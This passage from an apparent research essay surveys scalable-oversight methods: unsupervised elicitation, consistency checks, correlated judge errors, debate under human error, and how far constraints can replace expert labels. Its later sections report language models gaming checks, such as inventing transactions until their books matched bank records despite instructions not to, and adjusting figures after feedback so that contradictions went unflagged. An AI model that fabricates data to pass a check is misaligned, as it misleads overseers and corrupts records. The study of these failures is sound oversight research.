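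The researchers also used a faster version to build a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores replies during further training. When scored by another Anthropic reward model, the resulting assistant matched, on average, one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

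Human labels did better when the reward models were tested directly. With 5,000 pairs each, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels scored higher on average than the one trained on the model's own labels. It reached 66 per cent on two hard test sets where most of the reward models did little better than chance. A reward model trained on only 512 human labels did worse than the one trained on 5,000 of the model's own labels.

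### A simpler method does nearly as well

In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, took ICM apart to see which pieces mattered. They measured each method by the share of a gap that it recovered:

(accuracy with the method − accuracy without labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without labels).

ICM's 77.0 per cent on mathematics, for example, recovers 29.0 of a possible 30.1 points, or 96 per cent.

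The two most useful pieces were repeated self-labelling and enforced consistency. In repeated self-labelling, or *bootstrapping*, the model labels some examples, and those labels go into the prompt for the next batch. To enforce consistency on a mathematics problem, the researchers marked as true the solution that the model rated most likely to be right, along with any others that gave the same number. They marked the rest false. If the model rated every solution as more likely wrong than right, they marked them all false.

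A method that used only these two pieces recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap in prompting, depending on the dataset, and 91 to 99 per cent in fine-tuning. It was also much faster, labelling 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. ICM took hours to label 256 with a large Llama model, because every step has to recheck all the existing labels.

However, prompts with completely random labels recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap. Much of the improvement must therefore come from showing the model what the task looks like. This makes a high percentage less impressive, and Shrivastava and colleagues say that closing most of the gap on these datasets is "not a very high bar".

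The results also depended on the amount of data. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, but the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that a small training run mainly brings out knowledge already in the model, while a large one adds new knowledge, which the model's own labels can't supply.

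They also found problems in the original experiments. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule came from the answer key. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if the key gave them the same label, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the key marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all wrong. With this rule, a model that knows only that London is a capital could label all four correctly. Since removing the rule reduced accuracy only moderately, the leak from the answer key probably explains only part of the TruthfulQA result.

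On Alpaca, the published ICM code produced labels whose accuracy reached about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had finished 256 examples. Someone with an answer key could have stopped the search at peak accuracy, but the method is meant to work without one.

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect these techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge. They mainly worry that some false human beliefs are consistent with one another and prominent in a model's training text. Labels based on such beliefs would score well on both consistency and predictability. Even the blog-post result is weaker evidence than it looked, because in their own runs the model was right about 75 per cent of the time without any labels and 78 per cent with correct ones. Most of its advantage over people therefore didn't depend on ICM.

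### Consistent answers to the wrong question

The same worry came up with an earlier method, *contrast-consistent search*, introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). It trains a probe, without labels, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Hess and Levine linked this probe to their measure of incoherence. Across five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent when the researchers asked the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, the probe's accuracy did not fall.

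Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the negation rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can. Let *h* be 1 if the question mentions a city, say, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe returns *h* when the answer is "yes" and 1 − *h* when it is "no". Then the probe's training penalty is

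(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0,

which is the lowest possible value. The same calculation works for every other feature, so the rule can't single out truth.

The proof doesn't determine which feature a probe will learn, so they also ran experiments. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, and many of them learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. A standard statistical method that ignores the negation rule gave answers similar to those from contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the rule contributed little to the original results.

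Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to this problem. Random labels based on "Banana" and "Shed" satisfy a negation rule, but a model asked to judge film reviews should find them harder to predict than labels based on the reviews. This puts the weight on what the model learned in pretraining. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make that dependence explicit. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

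log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where the model supplies each probability. ICM's score is a close relative in which every label depends on all the others.

Qiu and colleagues study learning from a few correct labels and many unlabelled questions. A learner can prefer answers that are probable under some prior. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. They offer only a conjecture for learning with no labels. If they are right, the supervision comes from the pretraining text, so the method should fail where that text is a poor guide to the truth.

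Farquhar and colleagues doubted that adding more consistency rules would help. A language model has to predict text by people with many political and religious views, so it probably represents their beliefs in addition to its own best guess. Each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods under such conditions, including repeated self-labelling and contrast-consistent search, but not ICM itself. When the task was to identify which political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution reduced most methods'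 accuracy by more than 10 points, while extra punctuation usually reduced it by less than 5. Another dataset mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

One of their more encouraging results came from human labels on an easy task. The researchers wanted to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99 per cent of the unlabelled training examples were safe. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time, while no other method exceeded 75 per cent. With a smaller language model, the same probe did so only 67 per cent of the time. Combining easy labels with a consistency penalty, or pooling many probes, helped on some datasets but not reliably.

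### Using rules to find mistakes

Consistency rules can also test a trained model. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage.

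When answers violate a hard constraint, at least one of them is wrong, and the size of the violation sets a minimum for the error. If two answers should be equal but differ by *d*, at least one is off by *d*/2 or more.

The researchers used chess to try this on a system that is already far better than people. The system, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win) for the player to move. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect its rating. The table shows how often such changes shifted the rating by more than a given amount.

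| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

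Large failures were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move that reduced it to zero. Letting Leela search eight times as long reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random questions may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate on questions chosen to cause failures.

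The language models of the time broke the rules far more often. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9 per cent of forecasting questions and Bayes' rule, which connects conditional probabilities, on 58.8 per cent. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell to 2.9 per cent, but strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Training a model to pass one check may therefore not make it more consistent in general.

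### How well consistency tracks accuracy

A model can pass every check and still be wrong, so the useful question for a supervisor is whether more consistent models tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions about events in mid-2024 that happened after the models' training data ended. They treated forecasts as betting prices and measured the profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting contradictions between them. For forecasts *p* of an event and *q* of its negation, the profit is

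−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For the forecaster who gave 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, this is 0.043, the same as the guaranteed improvement in that forecaster's logarithmic score.

The table shows the correlation between this measure and the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation near 1 means the forecasters with the worst contradictions were also the least accurate.

| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
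| --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation rule's correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign on one of them. An evaluator who relied on one simple check could therefore have ranked the forecasters badly. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten rules combined. The sample was also small, built from eight language models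 with different prompts, and it left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50 per cent.

A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes several of the checks, including negation and rewording. By contrast, the 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58 per cent of the prediction-market pairs. A pair counted as a failure if the contradiction was at least as large as forecasting 0.5 and 0.6 for two opposite events.

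Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by enforcing the rules. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, corrected the forecasts as a group, and reported the corrected answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules the program enforced, but they weren't reliably more consistent with other rules or more accurate. The projection guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the program reports only one forecast from each group.

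### What people still have to decide

Someone has to choose the concept that the labels should follow. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing ICM on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that developers still need a human-written task description or set of principles. People must also check that the model interprets it as intended.

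The choice is harder when people disagree about the concept itself. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. For all four models tested, ICM's labels matched at least 81 per cent of the crowdsourced judgments in one collection. In another, the smallest Llama model reached 86 per cent on everyday morality but only 60 per cent on which of two outcomes was more pleasant. These scores measure agreement with the people who wrote the labels, so a developer who uses them has already decided whose morality the model should reproduce. The labels in the second collection came mostly from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

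People also have to establish which constraints hold. The rule that two different answers can't both be right holds for a sum with one numerical solution, but a question about cities with less rainfall than Boston can have many correct answers. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write the related questions and another model call to check them, for example to confirm that a supposed negation really was one. If the two questions leave out a possible outcome, an accurate forecaster will appear to contradict itself.

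Finally, developers need a test set with correct answers to tell whether a probe detects truth or Alice's opinion, and to notice when accuracy starts to fall. Canavan and colleagues warn that on tasks people can't check, a method could fail unnoticed until it does serious damage.

Noisy judgments can help with part of this. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether a high output from their probe meant "true" or "false". People who are right 60 per cent of the time could settle that instead. If their mistakes are unrelated to those of a probe that is right 71.2 per cent of the time, each person will agree with the correct interpretation on

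0.6 × 0.712 + 0.4 × 0.288 = 54 per cent

of the questions. About 580 such judgments would then identify the correct interpretation with 98 per cent probability, compared with 101 for the network that read every symbol perfectly or exactly backwards. Those judgments would not make the probe's answers any more accurate than 71.2 per cent.

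## Shared bias, wrong constraints and answers fitted to the check

The estimate that 580 rough judgments would settle the meaning of a probe's output holds only if people's mistakes are unrelated to one another and to the probe's mistakes. The methods described so far also need the rules to be true, and they favor answers that obey the rules. In practice, mistakes can be related, rules can be false, and wrong answers can obey the rules.

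### When judges share a mistake

Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. We can split each error into a part with variance ρσ², which all the judges share, and a part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², which is the judge's own. Averaging *n* judges shrinks only the second part, so the variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

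The table gives the standard deviation of the average when σ is 10.

| Correlation between judges | 1 judge | 10 judges | 100 judges | Unlimited judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.1, a hundred judges are about as informative as nine independent ones, and no number of judges can be more informative than 1/ρ, or ten, independent ones.

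Much weaker correlations between people's errors can still make majority votes less accurate. In the unknown-symbols example, 101 people who were each right 60 per cent of the time chose the right reading 98 per cent of the time. Suppose they answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. On a fifth of these, something misleading in the question cuts each person's chance of being right to 40 per cent. On the rest it is 65 per cent, so each person is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority gets almost all the ordinary questions right but only 2 per cent of the misleading ones, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time overall, and adding more voters would not raise that figure.

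The correlation in this example is only 0.04. Any two people agree on 54 per cent of the questions, compared with 52 per cent if their mistakes were independent, so an analyst who looked only at agreement rates could easily miss the problem.

A constraint exposes a shared error only if the error violates that constraint, as the intelligence analysts' inflated probabilities did. If every manager credits the same sale to the wrong division, the total still balances, and asking more managers will not reveal the mistake.

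### Mistakes that AI judges share

AI judges are cheap, so a developer can collect dozens of opinions, but *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) shows that this can achieve little. Panda took the published accounts of 43 large US companies, changed one figure in some copies, and asked language models whether each set of statements was consistent, giving them a checklist of common accounting relationships. In nine of the fourteen complete runs, the model flagged between 95 and 100 per cent of the unaltered accounts as wrong.

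A majority vote of the fourteen runs would not have fixed this, because it would have wrongly flagged at least 34 of the 43 unaltered sets. None of those nine runs cleared more than two of the unaltered sets, and a majority can clear a set only if at least two of the nine do. One run flagged none of the unaltered sets and still caught every altered one. The developer would have done better to find that judge, which requires some accounts whose status is already known.

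Models can also find the same kinds of mistake difficult. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, planted 23 types of contradiction in business documents and had six language models look for them. The models identified the right type in 72 per cent of attempts. The rate was 98 per cent for bank statements whose closing balance didn't fit the listed payments, but only 23 per cent for tax refunds that the documents didn't support. These differences between types imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 between two attempts at the same type. At that correlation, six judges are worth about three independent ones.

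The problem is worse if the judge shares mistakes with the system it judges. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of bookkeeping tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrongly reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. If one of these models had checked the other's answer, it might well have approved it.

### Requiring an argument to survive human error

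Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, propose a form of debate that allows for systematic human errors in unknown places. The debaters break a hard claim down into smaller questions that people can answer. The researchers assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of these questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debate then has an extra rule:

1. One AI system, Alice, defends the claim, and another, Bob, attacks it.
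2. Bob chooses a set of questions to contest, which may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate turns on one of these, Bob can replace the human answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. He can defeat a single chain of reasoning by changing one link. But if Alice has eleven sufficient arguments that share no questions, at least one survives. The rule therefore requires redundancy in arguments, much as an analyst needs overlapping equations to trace a bad figure.

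Some true claims have no such argument. A commenter on the proposal gave the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs bear on that question, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer.

The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. People may be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the discussion into that 1 per cent. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask and define ε over those, but they would still be assuming the error rate. When a commenter asked how anyone could verify ε without knowing the correct answers, one suggestion was to give larger expert teams more time on a sample of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. That would set ε by how much error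 the system can tolerate while still making useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

The proposal is theoretical. In practice, Bob can't list every contested question, so UK AISI suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question separately. Developers could then sample questions to check that the copy doesn't contest too many. But the copy would have to work out its whole strategy before the debate began, which could be very hard.

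### Working out what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to correct a mistake that evaluators share instead of guarding against it. They start from an experiment in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand praised it for grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat the praise as approval of grasping.

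Their model describes behaviour by a list of features. Let each row of B contain the strength of every feature as the evaluator perceives it in one example, and let *w* contain the value the evaluator puts on each feature. The evaluator's scores are then

f = Bw.

The developer knows B and *f*, solves for *w*, and applies those values to the features that are really there.

Several versions of *w* may fit the scores, but the ambiguity disappears if they all give the same value to every behaviour the system could produce. This holds whenever the true features of each possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the rows of B. The evaluator's perceptions may be wrong in particular cases, as long as together they cover everything that matters.

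In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator scores computer code, giving 2 points for valid code and deducting 10 for a security vulnerability. A valid but vulnerable program gets 2 points if the evaluator overlooks the vulnerability. If this happens every time, the scores contain no information about vulnerabilities and are even consistent with the evaluator liking them. But if the evaluator notices the vulnerability in one other valid program and gives it −8, the developer can work out the deduction of 10 and rescore the first program at −8, although the evaluator still thinks that program is fine.

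A known rule can replace one of the judgments. In another example, a child scores stories that differ in four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four suitable stories are enough to determine the child's four preferences. If the developer knows that the child always dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness, three are enough.

These calculations require the developer to know what the evaluators believed and what the system actually did, but people need help with oversight when the system's actual behavior is hard to establish. Lang and Forré show that a larger set of features is enough if it can represent the evaluator's features and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking such a set from an AI model's internal activity, but haven't tested this. Their main results also assume that the scores contain no random error.

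### Enforcing a false rule

The projection guarantee holds only if the truth lies in the feasible set. Suppose three divisions earned 50, 30 and 20 million, and their managers judged all three figures correctly. The analyst uses a total of 90 million because the record omits a late payment of 10 million. Projection then lowers each figure by 3.33 million, to 46.67, 26.67 and 16.67 million, which makes all three wrong.

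A slightly wrong total can still be useful when the judgments are poor. If *n* judgments have independent errors with variance σ² and the total is wrong by δ, the expected squared error after projection is

(n − 1)σ² + δ²/n,

compared with *n*σ² without it. Enforcing the total therefore helps only if δ is smaller than σ√n, the standard deviation of the sum of the judgments. For three managers with a σ of 4, this limit is 6.9. A total that is off by 3 reduces the expected squared error from 48 to 35, while a total that is off by 10 raises it to 65.

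Better judgments make a false rule more harmful. If the analyst averages 16 independent judgments for each division, σ falls to 1 and the limit on the total's error falls to 1.7. The total that was off by 3 helped before, but now it increases the error from 3 to 5. False rules can also do damage in training, as Chen and colleagues' false tagging rule did.

Many false rules are true rules with something missing. For example, a company's profit equals the increase in its retained earnings if it pays no dividends. If it earns 100 million and pays out 40 million, retained earnings rise by only 60 million, and an analyst who enforces the rule without the dividend condition will replace accurate figures with wrong ones.

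Rounding causes a similar problem. Ten items and their total, each rounded to the nearest million, can disagree by up to 5.5 million without any mistake. A checker has to allow for this difference to avoid rejecting correct accounts, but it will then miss small errors. When Panda rounded the figures as they are in real accounts, the best run still flagged none of the unaltered statements, but it caught only 79 per cent of the altered ones, down from 100 per cent.

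If a rule may be wrong, the analyst can treat it as another noisy measurement, as forecasters do when the total is also an estimate. Suppose the analyst gives the total of 90 million a standard deviation of 10 million and each manager's figure a standard deviation of 4 million. Changes to the managers' figures then make up about a third of the discrepancy, and each figure falls by 1.1 million instead of 3.3 million. This reduces the error caused by a wrong total, but only if the analyst suspects that the total may be wrong.

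### Warning signs in the residuals

One large residual may just mean that a judge was careless, but a false rule tends to produce residuals in the same direction repeatedly. If the recorded total is 10 million too low every month, the residuals in the three-division example will scatter around 10 million instead of zero. They will fail the chi-squared test for random error in about 30 per cent of months instead of 5 per cent. After a year, the average residual will typically be five standard errors from zero.

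Residuals that depend on circumstances can show what is missing from the rule. For example, a discrepancy that appears only in months when the company pays a dividend suggests that the rule ignores dividends.

However, managers who all overestimate by 3.33 million would produce the same residuals as a total that is 10 million too low. To tell the two apart, the analyst can ask other people who rely on different sources. If their figures violate the rule by the same amount, the rule is the more likely source of the error. A case with a known answer is more conclusive, because if the correct figures violate the rule, the rule is false.

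Overlapping rules can show that one of them is false before anyone makes a judgment. In the earlier table of revenue by division and half-year, the totals were 50 for each division, and 55 and 45 for the two halves. If someone records North's total as 40, the divisions add up to 90 and the half-years to 100. No set of figures can satisfy both sets of totals, so at least one total is wrong.

This check fails if the same omission affects several rules. Suppose a missing sale of 10 lowers both North's total and the first-half total. The two totals agree with each other, but the correct figures for North and for the first half each add up to 10 more than the recorded total. The same pattern earlier pointed to a mistake in North's first-half figure, so the analyst would change that figure from 30 to 20, even though 30 is correct. Someone should therefore look at the sales records before replacing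 a figure that the test flags.

A residual of exactly zero can also be a warning, because someone may have calculated one of the figures from the others. Panda did this for companies that don't report their total liabilities, by subtracting equity from assets. Those accounts balance automatically, so the balance can't reveal a mistake in any of the three figures.

### When feedback hides a contradiction

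An AI system that has information about a check can change its answer to pass it. Tumpati and colleagues tested what happens when a program shows a model where its accounts don't add up.

FinBalance, published in June 2026, contains 710 records from fictional businesses. Each is a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents covering a month, a quarter or a year. In 480 records, the model has to write the accounting entries, cite the documents that support each one, and report the final balance sheet. The other 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as a company relying on an expired tax exemption certificate to charge no tax. For these, the model should identify the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty. A certified accountant reviewed a sample of 143 records and rejected none.

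A program can also apply the model's entries to the opening balances and calculate the resulting balance sheet. The table shows how often each balance sheet was exactly right.

| Model | Balance sheet the model reported | Balance sheet calculated from its entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
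| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

The dated versions of these models range from July 2025 to April 2026, and GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort. Four of the six models often wrote the right entries but added them up incorrectly.

The balance sheet a model reports should match the one its entries imply, and a program can check this without having the correct answer. If a model reports current assets of $48,500 but its entries imply $51,300, the program returns the difference of $2,800 and lets the model revise its answer once. The researchers tried this with Gemini, Qwen and Haiku on the 143 records that the accountant had reviewed. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for all three models. The researchers compared the results with the correct balance sheets, so this was a real improvement.

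But the models became worse at identifying contradictory documents. The success rate fell by 13 points for Gemini (not statistically significant), 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. Only 23 of the 143 records contained contradictions, so these are net losses of three, four and twelve records. When Gemini received feedback twice, its gain on balance sheets grew slightly, to 35.8 points, but its loss on contradictions grew to 21.7 points and became significant.

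Tumpati and colleagues think this happens because the feedback concerns only the arithmetic. If a model has missed a contradiction, a message about mismatched totals makes it more likely to adjust the figures to agree than to check whether the documents conflict. This remains an interpretation, because they studied the models' answers but not the internal causes. A developer could try asking about contradictions separately, before giving any feedback on the totals.

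The check also doesn't test whether the documents support the entries, so a balance sheet can agree perfectly with its entries even if half of them cite the wrong documents. In the sample, 52 per cent of Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amounts did so. Stronger instructions about citations reduced that share by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4.

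### Making the books balance

A model can also pass a check by adding false information. In 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, in which language models kept the books of a real software company for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of a human accountant's after the first month. The balances later differed by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars.

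Even so, the models kept passing the test that compared their books with outside records. In a discussion on frontpage, readers quoted Penrose's explanation that models could invent transactions or bring in unrelated ones until the numbers matched, though Penrose had explicitly told the models not to. Some commenters pointed out that human bookkeepers do this too and call such an entry a plug.

For example, suppose the books show $9,400 and the bank shows $10,000 because a $600 payment is missing from the books. If the model adds an unrelated $600 transaction, the difference falls to zero, but the books now contain two mistakes. The analyst has also lost the discrepancy that would have led to the missing payment. Networks that learn reasoning shortcuts similarly satisfy a rule while using the wrong concepts.

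AccountingBench tested the models of mid-2025, and newer ones still make serious accounting mistakes. Benchek and colleagues tested nine models on 160 tasks in July 2026. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria on average, and no model completed more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Their test didn't measure whether models adjusted their answers to pass a check, so it can't show whether newer models do this less often.

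In one of their examples, Muse Spark 1.1 relied too heavily on a check while reviewing the costs that a law firm had advanced for its clients. The detailed record and the main accounts both showed a balance of zero, so the model concluded that the accounts needed no correction. But the balance was zero partly because the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of an advance. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document that explained how to treat them.

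### Rules to show and rules to hold back

Developers can show the system a constraint so that it can correct its answers, or withhold the constraint and use it to audit the finished answers. If the system has already used the constraint to revise an answer, the fact that the answer satisfies the constraint exactly is weaker evidence that it is right.

Suppose half of a system's answers are right, all the right answers pass a check, and a tenth of the wrong ones pass by luck. An answer that passes is right 91 per cent of the time. If the system learns to make every wrong answer pass, that figure falls to 50 per cent, and the check provides no information. A check stays informative if the system can't anticipate it.

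A rule held back for the audit can't improve the answer. The table of revenue by division and half-year has four unknown figures and three independent equations. If the errors are independent and equally large, using all three equations reduces the expected squared error to a quarter of its original level. Using two and keeping one for the audit reduces it only to half.

The held-back rule must also not follow from the rules the system has seen. The table has four row and column totals, but any three determine the fourth, so an answer that fits three of them will always pass an audit based on the fourth.

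A language model's training data already includes the rule that assets must equal liabilities plus equity, so developers can't keep that rule secret. They can instead withhold facts, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance or a total from a separate record, and use them to audit the model's answers. But if they retrain the model every time it fails the audit, it may gradually learn to pass that check too.

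## How many expert judgments a constraint can replace

Constraints can save experts' time because an expert writes a rule once and a computer can then apply it to every answer. The time saved depends on the task. If writing a check takes experts longer than marking the answers would, it isn't worth writing, even if no system has learned to pass it.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that constraints can stand in for experts has five premises:

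1. Every correct answer obeys the rule.
2. Checking the rule takes less expert time than judging the answer.
3. The judges' errors tend to break the rule.
4. Few answers satisfy the rule, or the judges are competent to choose among those that do.
5. The supervised system does not work against the check.

A constraint is useful only if it is true. In an eight-player knockout, the players' wins always add up to seven. But someone supervising an AI translator might wrongly require each translation to have as many sentences as the original, even though good translators often split a long sentence in two.

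*Checking takes little work.* A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. The rule that a literature review must cite only papers that support its claims is just as strict, but someone who knows the field has to read the papers to check it, which is most of the work of judging the review.

A constraint can only expose errors that break it. Checking the total will almost always reveal that a clerk mistyped a digit while copying payments from a bank statement, but it won't reveal that a training course was filed under travel, because total spending stays the same.

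*Rough judgments can settle what the constraint leaves open.* In the example of ▲ and ●, the rule left only two readings, so 101 rough judgments were nearly always enough to pick the correct one. By contrast, knowing one total for 50 divisions leaves (*n* − *k*)/*n*, or 98 per cent, of the expected squared error in the managers' estimates, so those estimates have to be good already.

*The system does not adjust its outputs to pass the check.* A program that reads electricity meters from photographs, one at a time, meets this condition because it doesn't know the building's total consumption and can't change its readings to match. The language models that kept a real company's books could see the bank balance, and they invented transactions until the books matched it.

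A supervisor can test some of this in advance by trying the rule on answers known to be correct and timing the check. It is harder to notice when the judges' mistakes satisfy the rule, or when the system has learned to satisfy it with wrong answers, because the wrong answers pass the check. To find them, the supervisor needs some answers that an expert has judged independently.

### Measuring how much a rule settles

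He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, proposed a way to compare rules with labels before training a model. Their measure, PABI, puts constraints, missing labels and wrong labels on one scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (only one answer left). In its practical form it is

S = √(1 − H / ln C),

where C is the number of possible answers and H is the *entropy*, a measure of the uncertainty that remains once the developer has used the information. If a rule leaves R equally likely answers, H is ln R.

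In the eight-player knockout, the rules reduce 65,536 possible sets of reports to 128. That gives

√(1 − ln 128 / ln 65,536) = √(1 − 7/16) = 0.75.

If a share *m* of the labels is missing and the rest are right, PABI is √(1 − *m*). The tournament rules are therefore worth as much as the correct number of wins for nine-sixteenths of the players, or four and a half out of eight. For labels that are wrong with probability ε, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other K − 1 options, the ratio H / ln C is

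(ε ln(K − 1) − ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)) / ln K.

By this formula, one report on each player would also score 0.75 if the spectators were right 84 per cent of the time, and 0.44 if they were right 60 per cent of the time.

| Information | PABI |
| --- | --- |
| The rules of an eight-player knockout | 0.75 |
| Comparisons among ten items must form an order | 0.72 |
| An inside tag must follow a begin tag or another inside tag (three tags, long sentences) | 0.35 |
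| A fifth of the labels missing, the rest right | 0.89 |
| The same fifth filled in by guessing among four options | 0.76 |

Based on the last two rows, judges should leave an answer blank when they don't know it, because a guess makes the labels they do know harder to trust. He et al. draw a similar conclusion for text, where some developers treat every missing tag as "not a name".

"Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision" tested its measure, PABI, by training networks to find names in text with missing labels, wrong labels, labels from a related task and mixtures of these. PABI had a correlation of 0.92 with how much each kind of information improved the network. This comparison included the tagging rule only alongside missing labels, so the result is weaker evidence about constraints on their own. The paper also predicts that PABI will work less well when a developer already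 has many correct labels.

PABI is mainly useful for measuring how much choice a rule leaves. Its practical formula counts the answers a rule excludes, whether or not the correct answer is among them, so a false rule that leaves 128 answers scores 0.75, the same as a true rule that leaves 128. It also gives no extra weight to excluding the mistakes that judges tend to make.

### Labels and hours saved

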